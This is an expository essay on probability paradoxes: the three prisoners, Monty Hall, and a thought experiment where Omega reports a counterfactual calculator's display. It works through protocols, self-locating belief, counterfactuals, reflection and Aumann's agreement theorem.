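In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer returns to the three prisoners. He says a prisoner who has no idea how the guard would choose between two names can't make a good Bayesian argument about his own chances. But a prisoner who ignores the protocol and simply updates on whatever he hears leaves himself open to paradox, and perhaps to manipulation by whoever supplies the information.

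Falk (1992) considers a version of the paradox in which only one of the three prisoners goes free. By the paradoxical reasoning, each prisoner could raise his chance of freedom to 1/2 just by imagining the warden's answer, and the three chances would add up to 3/2.

In the calculator example, suppose you treat every report of disagreement as a random draw, but Omega in fact follows the contrast rule. Using only true reports, Omega can then manipulate you into lowering your credence to 1/2 in every one of 10,000 tests, even though your display is right in about 9,900 of them.

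Coarsening at random, the condition under which you can ignore the protocol, holds only if the report is equally probable whether Q is even or odd. If you give the contrast rule probability *m* and the random rule probability 1 − *m*, the report's probabilities in those two cases are *m* + 0.01(1 − *m*) and *m* + 0.99(1 − *m*), which are equal only if *m* is 1. Any doubt about the contrast rule therefore gives the report some weight.

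However, two biased rules can cancel out. One Omega might report disagreement only when your calculator is wrong, to warn you, and another only when it is right, to test your confidence. If you knew which Omega you had met, you could work out from the report whether Q is even. If you think the two are equally likely, the report has a probability of 1/2 whether Q is even or odd, so your credence stays at 0.99.

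You can quickly distinguish the contrast rule from the random rule by watching Omega run repeated tests. If you start with a 1% credence in the contrast rule and then hear of disagreement on three tests in a row, you should be more than 99.9% sure that Omega is using it.

Grünwald and Halpern describe a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins which implies that reports alone can never show whether coarsening at random holds. For example, an Omega that searches for a disagreement on a randomly chosen 1.98% of tests, and for an agreement on the rest, reports disagreement as often as an Omega that follows the random rule. But a disagreement should lower your credence that your display is right to 1/2 under the random rule and leave it at 0.99 under the other. You need the answer key to tell the two rules apart. In 10,000 tests, each Omega reports about 198 disagreements, and your display is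 right in about 99 of those under the random rule and about 196 under the other.

### If you cannot give the rules probabilities

If you accept Shafer's point and have no basis for any particular value of *m*, one response is to keep every value. Your credence that Q is even is then a range, from 0.50 if Omega certainly follows the random rule to 0.99 if it certainly follows the contrast rule.

Gong and Meng (2017) study ranges of this kind in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*. In their version of the prisoners' story, A has a 1/3 chance of living before the guard says that B will die. If *q* is the probability that the guard names B when A is the one who lives, A's chance of survival afterwards is q/(1 + q), which could be anything from 0 to 1/2. This widening of an exact probability into a range is called dilation.

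Dilation can spread a credence over the whole range from 0 to 1. In another of their examples, Oreta and Tang are in a clinical trial that randomly assigns them different treatments. By symmetry, the chance that Oreta improves more is 1/2. Learning who got which treatment breaks that symmetry, and if you know nothing about the treatments, the chance could then be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens with the calculator if you allow for both the Omega that warns and the Omega that tests your nerve. Your credence of 0.99 spreads over the whole range whether Omega reports agreement or disagreement, so you know before Omega speaks that it will.

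The more serious problem with ranges is that evidence may never narrow them. The most widely used method, the generalized Bayes rule, updates each candidate probability separately and keeps the lowest and highest results. Gong and Meng show that if you start without prior information, no data can narrow the range under this rule, however strong the data are. Suppose you allow *m* to be anything from 0 to 1, and Omega reports disagreement on 100 tests in a row. Someone who began with almost any definite value would be practically certain of the contrast rule. Your range for *m* still includes 0, because a credence of exactly 0 never rises, and your credence about the hundredth formula still runs from 0.50 to 0.99.

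Picking one number from the range instead is risky if you do it after you hear the report. Prisoner A might take the most hopeful figure, 1/2, whichever name the guard gives. That figure is correct after "B" only if the guard always names B when the guard could name either, and correct after "C" only if the guard always names C in that case. Each assumption is plausible on its own, but they can't both be true. Gong and Meng trace the paradox to combinations like this one.

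A cautious person might choose the credence with the smallest expected penalty under the least favorable rule. *Robust Probability Updating* deals with messages whose mechanism is unknown. In the calculator case, suppose your penalty is the square of the distance between your credence that Q is even and the truth, counting 1 for even and 0 for odd. After the report, a credence of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 whatever the rule is. A credence of 0.99 gives an expected penalty of about 0.49 if the draw was random, so the cautious choice is 0.5.

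Now suppose you make the same cautious choice before Omega speaks, by settling how you will respond if it reports disagreement. If it reports agreement, you will move to 0.9999. The expected penalties are:

| Your plan if Omega reports disagreement | Under the contrast rule | Under the random rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| Drop to 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.0050 |

Staying at 0.99 is now the cautious plan. It does worse than dropping to 0.50 if Omega draws at random, but such an Omega rarely reports disagreement, whereas one that follows the contrast rule always does. The objection to worst-case reasoning is that it recommends 0.99 before the report and 0.50 after it, even though you had planned for that report. Judging the worst case after the report ignores how much more often the contrast rule leads to that report than random drawing does.

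The remaining option is to appeal to symmetry, which works well in Monty Hall. If nothing distinguishes Door 2 from Door 3, you have no more reason to suspect the host of preferring one than the other, so your average value for *q* is 1/2. Your probability of winning by switching depends only on that average, so it is 2/3.

It works less well for Omega, because the contrast rule and the random rule aren't interchangeable the way two doors are. You might still give them 1/2 each, which makes your credence 0.98. But someone else could divide the random rule into 99 versions, according to how Omega generates its random numbers, and give each version the same weight as the contrast rule. That makes *m* 0.01 and the credence 0.67.

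*Using Bayesian reasoning to resolve probability paradoxes*, a LessWrong post, suggests giving more weight to simpler algorithms for producing a statement. It also says such paradoxes are underdefined until you assume a prior. Favoring simpler algorithms helps little here, because "draw a world and report it" and "find a world that disagrees and report it" are about equally short.

As a fallback, Shafer asks only that the choice of information not be systematically biased. He admits that he can't make this more precise without specifying a mechanism, which would mean supplying the missing protocol. The calculator example shows why precision is needed, because both rules treat "even" and "odd" alike and so are unbiased in one natural sense, yet they lead to credences of 0.99 and 0.50.

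None of these methods produces a value of *m* without assumptions, but you may not need an exact one. If the contrast and random rules are the only candidates, Q is more likely to be even than odd for every value of *m* above 0, so "even" is the better answer for your own test sheet. To accept a bet that pays $1 if Q is even and costs you $9 if it is odd, you need a credence above 0.9 that Q is even. You will have that if you started with more than about an 8% credence that Omega was looking for a disagreement.

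## Which alternate worlds are in the pool and how they are made

Under the random rule, Omega draws a world from a pool. So far, every world in that pool has had the same formula and the same kind of calculator, but Omega could draw from many other pools. You need to know which worlds are in the pool and how much weight each one has before you can work out what to believe from a random draw.

Suppose the pool contains two worlds. In one your calculator shows "even", in the other "odd", and nothing else differs up to that point. If Omega weights them by the calculator's reliability, hearing about the "odd" world lowers your credence to 1/2, as before. If Omega flips a fair coin to choose, it picks the "odd" world half the time whatever Q is, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and your credence stays at 0.99.

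### Three possible pools

The narrowest natural pool contains the worlds that shared your history until you finished typing and split from yours as the calculator ran. Each outcome is weighted by the physical chance that the calculator produces it. If the calculator's errors come from quantum events and the many-worlds interpretation is right, these are the weights that quantum theory gives to the branches. Counting "even" and "odd" as one branch each would weight them equally, as the fair coin does. With the proper weights, learning that a copy disagrees with you moves your credence to 1/2.

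A wider pool contains every world where you exist. The weights might be the chances, as of your birth, of everything that has happened since, though nothing about the problem singles out your birth as the starting date. In most of these worlds you never took the test and have no opinion about Q, so Omega needs a policy for those. Suppose it keeps drawing until it finds a world where you have an opinion, and then tells you only that opinion. Some copies will have used less reliable methods than you did. If half used a calculator like yours and half guessed, a copy believes "odd" with probability 0.255 if Q is even and 0.745 if Q is odd. Learning that a copy believes "odd" then lowers your credence that Q is even only to 0.97.

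The widest pool contains all conceivable worlds. No physical process produces them, so there are no chances to use as weights, and you can't give each world the same positive weight if there are infinitely many. You might instead use the credences you had before you observed anything, or favor simpler worlds. On either scheme, the pool and its weights are the same whichever world is actual, so a draw from it gives you no evidence about which world you are in. It can still give you evidence about the parity of Q if arithmetic is the same in every world in the pool, because the proportion of "odd" displays then depends on Q.

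### The fact in dispute has to be shared

Tyrrell McAllister, a commenter in the 2011 discussion, offered a version of the problem without mathematics. You shake a sealed box with a loose coin inside and set it on the table. A scanner that is right 99% of the time, and whose errors are random, reads the coin through the lid and shows "heads". Omega then asks you to consider a world where the coin landed the same way as yours but the scanner showed "tails". Nesov replied that this version was no different from the one with the calculator.

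In the coin case, your credence depends on what "the same way" means. If Omega draws a world at random from those that split from yours after the coin settled, your copy's scanner read the same coin as yours. Its "tails" cancels your "heads", and your credence in heads falls to 1/2. If the worlds split before you shook the box, and the coin lands afresh in each, your copy's scanner shows "tails" half the time regardless of how your coin landed. Your credence stays at 0.99 because your copy's scanner read a different coin.

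You may not know which kind of world Omega drew. Suppose there is a probability *s* that the other world shares your coin's position, and that otherwise its coin is an independent fair toss. The probability that your copy's scanner shows "tails" is then:

P(copy sees "tails" | your coin is heads) = 0.01*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*)

P(copy sees "tails" | your coin is tails) = 0.99*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*)

If *s* is 0.5, these come to 0.255 and 0.745, the same figures as for the pool in which half the copies guessed. A scan of an unrelated coin is worth no more to you than a guess. Other values of *s* give:

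| Chance that the other world shares your coin's position | Chance of hearing that your copy saw "tails" | Your new credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 26% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 6.8% | 0.86 |
| 99% | 2.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 2.0% | 0.50 |

A small doubt about whether the coin is shared makes a large difference. Two scans of one coin disagree about 2% of the time, while scans of unrelated coins disagree half the time, so disagreement is evidence that the coins are unrelated. If you start out 50% confident that your copy's coin lies the same way as yours for the same reason, a report that your copy disagrees with you lowers that to less than 4%.

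Omega could also draw only from worlds where the coin landed the opposite way from yours. A copy who saw "tails" would then make you surer of heads, with odds of 9,801 to 1, because an accurate scanner would show "tails" in the copy's world if your own coin landed heads.

Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, use the same kind of mixture in a psychological model of how people think about what might have happened. Each background condition in the imagined world keeps its actual value with probability *s*, which they call stability, and otherwise gets a new value drawn from the usual distribution. The value of *s* that best fits their experiments is 0.53, which would put your credence in heads at 0.97. But that value describes how people imagine alternatives, so we can't use it to infer how Omega draws worlds. Their suggestion that stability could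 represent how recently two worlds separated is more useful here. If a world split from yours a second before the scan, its coin almost certainly landed the same way as yours, but if it split off last week, any match is probably luck.

The parity of a formula doesn't change with history in this way, but the question on the test might. If the worlds split before the examiner chose a formula, and Omega tells you only that your copy answered "odd" to the question with the same number, your copy may have typed in a different formula. With 100 equally likely, unrelated formulas, *s* is 0.01 and your credence falls only from 0.99 to 0.9898. If Omega adds that the formula was Q, your credence falls to 1/2.

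### Fixed but unknown

Even with the same formula in both worlds, commenters disagreed about what it means to hold Q fixed. FAWS insisted that Q is the same in the counterfactual and actual worlds. shokwave answered that you are unsure of both Q's parity and the calculator, so you have to keep both possibilities open for each. Even in a deterministic universe, where a coin could land only one way, we can consider the case where it comes up tails.

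shokwave imagined that Fermi and Neumann had worked out long ago whether Q is even or odd and sealed the answer in a safe. The answer in the safe is the same whichever display you see. FAWS said this leaves only two cases. Either Q is even and only your calculator is right, or Q is odd and only your copy's is right.

By then FAWS and shokwave agreed on more than they seemed to think. A fact can be the same in every world in the pool even if you don't know what it is. FAWS was right that the calculators can't both be correct, and shokwave was right that this doesn't tell you which one is. As another commenter pointed out, knowing that the coin landed the same way in both worlds doesn't justify considering only worlds where it landed heads.

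However, the relative odds of the two cases FAWS listed depend on how Omega chose the alternate world. The first case is 99 times as probable as the second if Omega stipulated the other display, but the two are equally probable if Omega drew the world at random.

The reasoning can also be run in reverse, which troubled shokwave. Someone who sees "odd" could consider a world with an "even" display and conclude just as confidently that the calculator there had erred. This isn't a contradiction, since the two people have different evidence. They also have unequal weight, because the display that matches Q's actual parity has 99% of the weight in the pool. The policy of staying at 0.99 therefore serves most of the pool well, even though someone in it is confidently wrong.

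McAllister explained the distinction using two kinds of probability. The calculator's 99% can be a proportion of worlds, because the calculator works in some and fails in others. But Q is either even in all of those worlds or odd in all of them, so the 50% you gave to Q's being even before you used the calculator can't be a proportion of them. You are unsure which of two pools you are in.

Nesov himself clarified that a counterfactual is an event, not a particular possible world. In probability theory an event is a set of possibilities, so the event "the display shows 'odd'" includes every world that fits the description. A few high-level properties don't pick out a single world. On this reading Omega has not drawn a world from the pool, so your credence should stay at 0.99.

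It also follows that a random draw can carry no information. If Omega picks at random only from worlds where the display shows "odd", it is following the contrast rule and was certain to report an "odd" display.

### Changing the display, the machine or the run

The commenter cousin_it suspected that the problem was confusing because it combined several different counterfactual worlds, and asked exactly where Omega's world departs from the actual one. cousin_it said you should tell Omega to write "even" if Omega changes only the display, but "odd" if it fixes an error in the calculator's inner workings.

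If Omega overwrote the display, the display no longer depends on Q, so it can't be evidence about Q, and your credence that Q is even stays at 0.99. If Omega had to fix an error to get "odd", your own calculator made that error, so Q is odd and your credence should fall to 0. If Omega had to break a working calculator, your credence should rise to 1. If Omega says only that it changed the inner workings until the display came out the other way, your credence stays at 0.99, because there is a 99% chance that it broke a working calculator and a 1% chance that it repaired a faulty one.

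Omega could instead leave the machine alone and run it again with fresh noise. If Omega would have told you the result either way, an "odd" display should move your credence to 1/2. One reader in the discussion first thought of the other world as a second run of an identical scanner, which suggested fifty-fifty. The reader then noticed that this run was bound to return a different answer and decided not to update, which is correct if Omega fixed the result in advance.

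The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard formal treatment of changes like these. His causal models represent causes as arrows between variables. To work out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, you set it to that value by an *intervention*, which removes the arrows leading into the variable and leaves those leading out. In the calculator's case, you cut the arrow from Q to the display. The "odd" display still affects what your copy believes, but it is no longer connected with Q. The commenter lukstafi described changing position on this point, first treating the display as a fictional observation still connected with Q and later arguing from Pearl's kind of counterfactual.

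The difference can be large. Lucas and Kemp give the example of a household that cooks bacon 90% of the time. Cooking bacon sets off the smoke alarm 90% of the time, and nothing else does. Today there was bacon and the alarm sounded. In the counterfactual world the alarm is silent, and each background condition has a stability of 0.5, meaning a 0.5 chance of being copied from today. If someone disabled the alarm there, the probability that bacon was cooking is 0.95, which is 0.5 for copying today's state plus half of the usual 0.9. If the alarm was simply silent, the probability is only 0.487, because the absence of bacon would explain the silence.

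Both figures follow from the model. Without tampering, the alarm sounds if there is bacon and conditions such as air currents let the smoke reach it. Each has probability 0.95, so the probability of silence is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The probability of silence *with* bacon is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which is 48.7% of 0.0975.

If we treat the calculator the same way, intervening on the display leaves your credence at 0.99, while observing "odd" from a fresh run lowers it to 1/2. The latter is still 1/2 if some of the noise carries over from your run, for the reason given earlier about machines that share results. But if all the noise carries over and Q is the same, the other display must match yours, so it can show "odd" only through an intervention.

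The model doesn't determine which treatment to use for Omega's report. In their example, we want to know about bacon in the imagined world and already know what happened in this one. In yours, Q is unknown and the same in both worlds, so a conclusion about the other world also applies to your own. You are justified in treating "odd" as an observation only if something was actually read, the process could have produced "even", and Omega would have reported "even" if it had.

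Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, prefers to use only ordinary conditional probability, without interventions, but notes that a Bayesian can't condition on something with probability zero. You have seen your own display show "even", so you can't condition on its having shown "odd", but you can condition on what a different display showed in a world that Omega drew, because you haven't seen that display.

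You can also make an alternate world by keeping the causal laws as they are and changing the background conditions. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops this approach, which explains a changed effect by changing its causes, and shows that the results can differ from those of an intervention. In McAllister's example, an unaltered scanner can show "tails" because the coin landed tails and the scanner was right, or because the coin landed heads and the scanner was wrong. If you resample both the coin and the noise, the first explanation is 99 times as probable as the second. You should then be 99% sure that your copy's coin landed tails, while remaining 99% sure that yours landed heads.

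*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that you can allow or forbid this sort of backtracking by choosing which variables to hold fixed. For the coin in the box, this choice matters more than what the method is called. If you hold the coin's position fixed and let only the scanner's noise vary, your copy's reading is again evidence about your coin, and a "tails" from a randomly chosen copy moves your credence to 1/2.

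### The most similar world

Omega might tell you about the most similar world in which your display shows "odd", instead of drawing one from the pool. The philosopher David Lewis used similarity to analyze statements about what would have happened. Schwarz's *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin* explains that, by Lewis's standards for deterministic worlds, the closest worlds match ours perfectly over as much of space and time as possible without large and varied violations of the laws of nature. A small violation is acceptable, such as one in the calculator's circuit just before the display lights up.

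There is a closest "odd" world of this kind whether Q is even or odd, so learning that your copy there saw "odd" leaves your credence that Q is even at 0.99. Learning *how* close that world is might change your credence. Suppose the calculator measures a voltage that should be well above zero if Q is even and equally far below zero if Q is odd, and it errs when symmetric noise pushes the voltage across zero. Correct readings are then usually far from zero, and wrong ones are usually close to it. If Omega tells you that the slightest change in your voltage would have given "odd", your voltage was very close to zero. A voltage right at zero is as probable if Q is odd as if it is even, so your credence should fall to about 1/2.

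Schwarz stresses that Lewis meant these standards only for deterministic worlds and treated chancy ones separately. In a chancy world, the calculator can show "odd" without any miracle. That doesn't change the answer for Q, but it complicates the coin case. Schwarz discusses an example from Sydney Morgenbesser in which you bet that a fair coin will land tails and it lands heads. It is natural to say you would have won if you had bet on heads. This assumes the coin would still have landed heads, although it could have landed either way.

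The same assumption can determine what you learn from Omega. Suppose you chose between two equally good scanners before shaking the box, and Omega tells you that the other one would have shown "tails". Omega was going to report that scanner's reading whatever it was. If the coin would have landed the same way in that alternate world, you have a second reading of the same toss, and your credence in heads should drop from 0.99 to 1/2. If the coin is tossed again in that world, the reading is of a different toss, and your credence should stay at 0.99.

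A common response to Morgenbesser's case is to hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the change. This favors a credence of 1/2, as long as your choice of scanner doesn't affect how you shake the box. If reaching for the other scanner would have jogged your arm, the coin might well have landed differently, and the right credence is somewhere in between.

It is safer for Omega to say outright that the coin landed the same way in both worlds, as in McAllister's version, than to rely on the coin landing before the worlds differ. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues that Lewis's analysis often fails to make the past independent of later changes, even in ordinary cases, once we consider the physics of irreversible processes. If he is right, similarity between the worlds doesn't guarantee that an earlier coin toss has the same result in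 both.

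## Which copy is told, and when its belief is read

In the cases so far, Omega was certain to visit you whatever your calculator showed. If Omega chooses whom to visit, the visit can be evidence about Q before Omega says anything. The choice of whom to visit can matter as much as the choice of which world to report.

Suppose there are 100 copies of you, all equally real, perhaps in different branches of a quantum world. They all typed in the same formula, and exactly 99 got the right answer. You are one of them, but you don't know which, and you saw "even". Omega tells every copy it visits about a copy who saw the opposite. Such a copy always exists, so if Omega visits you, it will tell you this whether Q is even or odd. Anything you learn must therefore come from the fact that Omega visited you.

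### Four ways to choose whom to visit

If Q is even, 99 copies saw "even" and one saw "odd". If Q is odd, the numbers are reversed. Your display therefore gives you odds of 99 to 1 that Q is even, and a visit changes them to

**99 × P(Omega visits you | Q even) / P(Omega visits you | Q odd),**

where both probabilities take it as given that you saw "even".

If Omega visits everyone, both probabilities are 1. If it draws one copy from all 100, both are 1/100. Your odds stay at 99 to 1 in either case.

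Now suppose Omega always visits exactly one copy who saw "even". If Q is even, 99 copies saw "even", so your chance of a visit is 1/99. If Q is odd, you are the only one who did, so Omega is certain to visit you. The odds that Q is even are therefore 99 × (1/99) to 1, or 1 to 1.

The commenter FAWS described a fourth procedure in 2011. Omega picks a world at random, picks another at random from those with the opposite display, and tosses a coin to decide which of the two to visit and which to mention. The pair always contains the one copy whose calculator was wrong and one of the 99 others. If Q is even, your calculator was right, so you have a 1/99 chance of being in the pair and a 1/198 chance of a visit. If Q is odd, your calculator was wrong, so you are certainly in the pair and have a 1/2 chance of a visit.

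| How Omega chooses | Chance it visits you if Q is even | Chance it visits you if Q is odd | Your credence that Q is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits all 100 copies | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Draws one copy from all 100 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 0.99 |
| Always visits exactly one copy who saw "even" | 1/99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Forms an opposite pair and tosses a coin | 1/198 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

Without the coin in FAWS's procedure, your credence would stay at 0.99. If Omega visited the first copy it picked and mentioned the second, it would be drawing one copy from all 100. The coin sends half of the visits to the copy whose calculator erred, although that copy is only one of the 100.

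FAWS also remarked that if Omega only ever arrived in "even" worlds, you should be at 50% no matter what. That is right if Omega makes exactly one such visit, which cancels your evidence from seeing "even". If Omega visits every copy who saw "even", you are certain of a visit whether Q is even or odd, so you should stay at 0.99. A limit of ten visits only weakens your evidence. If Omega visits ten "even" copies, or all of them when there are fewer than ten, your odds that Q is even are 10 to 1, a credence of about 0.91.

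The copies need not be real for this to work. Suppose there is only one test, and Omega always visits you if your calculator erred but only one time in 99 if it worked. A visit then lowers your credence in the calculator's answer to 1/2 in the same way.

### Reasoning about which copy you are

The odds of 99 to 1 rest on the assumption that you are equally likely to be any of the 100 copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) calls beliefs about your own position in the world self-locating, as opposed to beliefs about what the world is like. There are two well-known proposals for reasoning from them.

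Under the *self-sampling assumption*, which Nick Bostrom defends in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), you reason as if you were randomly selected from your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you give a possible world more weight the more people it contains in your situation. According to LessWrong's entry *Self-Indication Assumption*, Dennis Dieks proposed this assumption in 1992 to rebut the Doomsday argument, which uses our place in history to argue that humanity will probably end fairly soon.

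The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions both reproduce the table. Self-sampling uses the fraction of copies who saw "even" and got a visit, and self-indication uses the number of them. When Omega visits everyone, the fraction is 99/100 if Q is even and 1/100 if it is odd, and the numbers are 99 and 1. When Omega visits exactly one "even" copy, the fraction is 1/100 and the number is 1 whether Q is even or odd. The two assumptions give the same ratios because there are 100 copies whatever Q is.

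Self-sampling and self-indication would give different answers if the number of copies depended on Q. Suppose there are 100 copies if Q is even and 10,000 if Q is odd, 99% of the calculators are right in either case, and Omega visits every copy. If you saw "even", self-sampling still gives a probability of 0.99 that Q is even. Self-indication gives slightly less than 1/2, because 99 copies saw "even" if Q is even and 100 did if Q is odd.

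Self-sampling also depends on the reference class, which has to include the copies who saw "odd". If you counted only copies who saw "even", then seeing "even" would be certain whatever Q is, and you would have to ignore your own calculator.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that there is no rationally compelling way to assign credences that are purely about which observer you are, although it accepts rational constraints on credences that are only superficially self-locating. This objection may not apply to the calculator example. You know the physical chance that the machine in front of you errs, and Omega's lottery has physical chances too, so you can calculate the figures in the table without first deciding how likely you are to be copy number 12.

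### Whether you are the copy

Will Sawin, another commenter in the 2011 thread, suggested that *we* are the counterfactual, and that the calculator really showed "odd".

One literal reading is that there is a single physical test, and Omega runs a simulation of you in which the display shows the opposite of the real one. The simulation is detailed enough to have experiences like yours, and Omega speaks to both of you. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga considers a villain who learns that somebody has created a duplicate of him, and argues that the villain should then give equal probability to being the duplicate and to being Dr. Evil.

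In the test, if you are the real test-taker, the real display shows "even", and Q is even with probability 0.99. If you are the simulation, the real display shows "odd", and the probability that Q is even is 0.01. Weighting the two possibilities equally gives a probability of 0.50 that Q is even. Being 90% sure that you are real would give 0.892.

The answer depends on when Omega runs the simulation. Suppose it does so only if the real display shows "odd", to find out what you would have said on seeing "even". Every test then contains exactly one person who saw "even" and heard from Omega, so self-indication gives a credence of 1/2 that Q is even. Self-sampling gives about 0.66, because when the real display shows "odd", the test contains two people and only one of them saw "even". The probability of being someone who saw "even" is therefore 0.99 + 0.01 × ½ = 0.995 if Q is even, and 0.01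 + 0.99 × ½ = 0.505 if Q is odd.

Sawin's worry doesn't apply if the simulated copy never meets Omega. Meeting Omega would then show that you are not the simulation, and you could keep your belief at 0.99.

### "Some copy" and "this copy"

You walk into a room just as somebody rolls a double six, and you conclude that they must have been rolling for a long time. Ian Hacking named this the inverse gambler's fallacy in a 1987 article. A long session makes it more likely that *some* roll was a double six, but no more likely that the roll you saw was one.

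Roger White made a similar objection in 2000 to an argument for many universes. Our universe's physical constants seem finely tuned for life, and many universes would make it more likely that some universe is like that. White argued that many universes would not make it more likely that *this* one is. Bostrom denies that the many-universes argument commits Hacking's fallacy, since nobody could have found themselves in a universe without observers.

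How you came to see the roll matters. Suppose the plan was equally likely to be one roll or a hundred, and you were waiting outside to be called in if a double six came up. The chance of a call is about 3% with one roll and 94% with a hundred, so if you are called, you should be about 97% sure that a hundred rolls were planned.

At least one of the 100 copies saw "odd" whether Q is even or odd, so learning this gives you no evidence about Q. Learning that copy number 37 saw "odd" does give you evidence if Omega chose number 37 before looking at any displays. If Q is even, there was a 1/99 chance that number 37 had the one faulty calculator. If Q is odd, the faulty calculator is yours, and number 37 was certain to see "odd". Your credence that Q is even therefore falls from 0.99 to 1/2. But if Omega looked for a copy who saw "odd", choosing at random if there were several, and then told you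 its number, you had a 1/99 chance of hearing "37" in either case, so your credence stays at 0.99.

The Bayesian rule is to update on everything you have learned. Peter Fisher Epstein argues that this rule leads to mistakes in several examples, and *The Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022) defends it against him. For number 37, the more specific sentence is better than the vaguer one only once you add how Omega arrived at the number.

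The fact that *you* saw "even" matters in the same way. When Omega visits all 100 copies, an outsider who hears only that some visited copy saw "even" should keep a probability of 1/2, because that was bound to happen. Your probability should be 0.99, because you may regard yourself as a copy picked without regard to its display, and such a copy was not bound to see "even".

### Beliefs before and after the report

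Suppose again that the calculators have independent errors. Omega draws two copies at random and speaks to both, and you know it does this. It could tell you what your copy believed after reading the display, or what your copy believes after hearing from Omega.

The earlier belief is easy to interpret because it only reveals what your copy's display showed. You update to 1/2 or 0.9999, as under the random rule.

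Your copy's final belief is harder to determine, because it depends on what Omega tells the copy about *your* final belief, which in turn depends on what Omega tells you. An honest Omega can only announce figures that are still true after you and your copy have heard them.

Suppose the predictor tried to say that your copy ends up 99% sure that Q is odd. You would infer that your copy saw "odd", and your credence that Q is odd would move to 1/2. Your copy, told that you end up 99% sure that Q is even, would also move to 1/2, so the announcement would be false.

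"Your copy ends up at 1/2" is a consistent report when the displays differ. Hearing it, you infer that your copy saw "odd", since otherwise you would both have become surer, and you go to 1/2. Your copy does the same. When both displays show "even", "your copy ends up at 0.9999" is consistent for similar reasons. If Omega treats you both alike and always states an exact credence that Q is even, these are the only consistent reports for someone who saw "even".

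Hearing that the copy ends up at 1/2 is as strong a reason to drop to 1/2 as hearing that it started out 99% sure of "odd", even though a copy at 1/2 may sound as if it has no opinion worth considering. A copy at 0.9999 has already counted your display, so its odds of 9,801 to 1 are the odds you should have too. Multiplying them by your own 99 would count your calculator twice.

A vaguer report, which gives only your copy's final confidence in its own display, can be true in more than one way. Omega could tell every copy, "Your copy ends up 99% sure of whatever its display showed." Nobody learns anything from this, so everybody stays 99% sure of their own display, and the statement is true. Omega could instead say "50% sure" to pairs whose displays differ and "99.99% sure" to pairs whose displays match, and that would also be true. Honesty alone doesn't determine which report Omega gives,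 so you need to know which policy it follows.

### Deferring to another self

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called *reflection*, which links what you believe now to what you will believe later:

**P(Q even | tomorrow your credence that Q is even will be *x*) = *x***

If you learn that you will be 80% sure of a claim tomorrow, you should be 80% sure of it today. This is sensible when you will know at least everything you know now, but a bad idea if you expect to forget something important or take a drug that makes you gullible.

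The principle doesn't extend to a counterfactual copy of you who saw "odd". The copy is as careful as you are, but it has a different reading in place of yours, not additional evidence. Deferring to it would move your credence from 0.99 to 0.01, whereas the random rule moves it only to 1/2 and the contrast rule leaves it at 0.99.

Reflection also implies that your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. This fails for copies too. After seeing "even", you expect a random copy to have credence 0.99 with probability 0.9802 and credence 0.01 with probability 0.0198. The average is about 0.971, while your own credence is 0.99.

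Before the display lit up, you could have gone on to see either "even" or "odd". Reflection applied to both outcomes, and your credence of 1/2 was the average of your two possible later credences, 0.99 and 0.01. Once the display shows "even", you can no longer become the copy who saw "odd".

Deferring to a copy does work when the pair is random and the beliefs are final. A copy who has heard from Omega has evidence from both readings, so you should match its credence exactly, whether 1/2 or 0.9999.

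### Agreeing to disagree

Under the contrast rule, you stay 99% sure that Q is even and your copy stays 99% sure that Q is odd. Each of you can know this about the other without changing your mind. This looks like something the economist Robert Aumann proved impossible in 1976.

The theorem, as Caie states it in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief*, assumes that people start from the same prior probabilities, update them on everything they know, and know what they do and don't know. It also assumes that all of this is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If their credences in some claim are also common knowledge, those credences must be equal.

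You and your copy satisfy the theorem's premise about priors, but not its premise that your credences are common knowledge. If your copy is counterfactual, there is no world in which you both exist and know things about each other. The theorem compares two people in one world, and it doesn't rule out one person believing different things depending on what a display shows.

If the copies are real, the premise can still fail. Suppose Omega visits all 100, and Q is even. It tells you and 98 others about the one copy who saw "odd", but it tells that copy about only one of the 99 of you. You know what that copy believes, but it was probably not told about you.

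Suppose Omega tries to fix this by connecting you to an opposite copy by telephone. It can connect only one such pair, because only one of the 100 calculators erred. Your chance of getting the call is 1/99 if your calculator worked and 1 if it didn't, so after getting the call you should assign probability 1/2 to your calculator having worked. Your copy reaches 1/2 by the same reasoning, so you agree.

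Suppose instead that everyone knows Omega searches only on behalf of copy number 1. You are number 1 and saw "even", and Omega puts you in touch with number 37, who saw "odd". You stay at 0.99. For number 37, the two displays cancel out, but the search is informative, because it was bound to end at number 37 if Q is even and could have ended at any of 99 copies if Q is odd. Number 37 should therefore also become 99% sure that Q is *even*, so you agree again, this time on your original answer.

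Caie shows that self-locating beliefs can make the theorem fail even when all of its premises seem to hold. In one example there are two possible worlds and two people, each of whom knows who they are. The shared prior gives 1/8 to being the first person in world 1, 3/8 to being the second person in world 1, 3/8 to being the first in world 2 and 1/8 to being the second in world 2. The first person's credence in world 1 is therefore 1/4 and the second person's is 3/4. These credences are common knowledge, but neither person has reason to change theirs, because under the shared prior, who you are is evidence about which world is actual.

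A natural fix is to require the prior to give everyone within a world equal weight. Caie proves that this restores agreement if everyone you might have been shares in the common knowledge. It isn't enough if you might be an outsider, because then you can be unsure whether the other person knows about *you* or about somebody else. Caie therefore requires each person to know that their own state of knowledge is common knowledge in the group. The telephone call meets this requirement, but separate visits to 100 copies do not.

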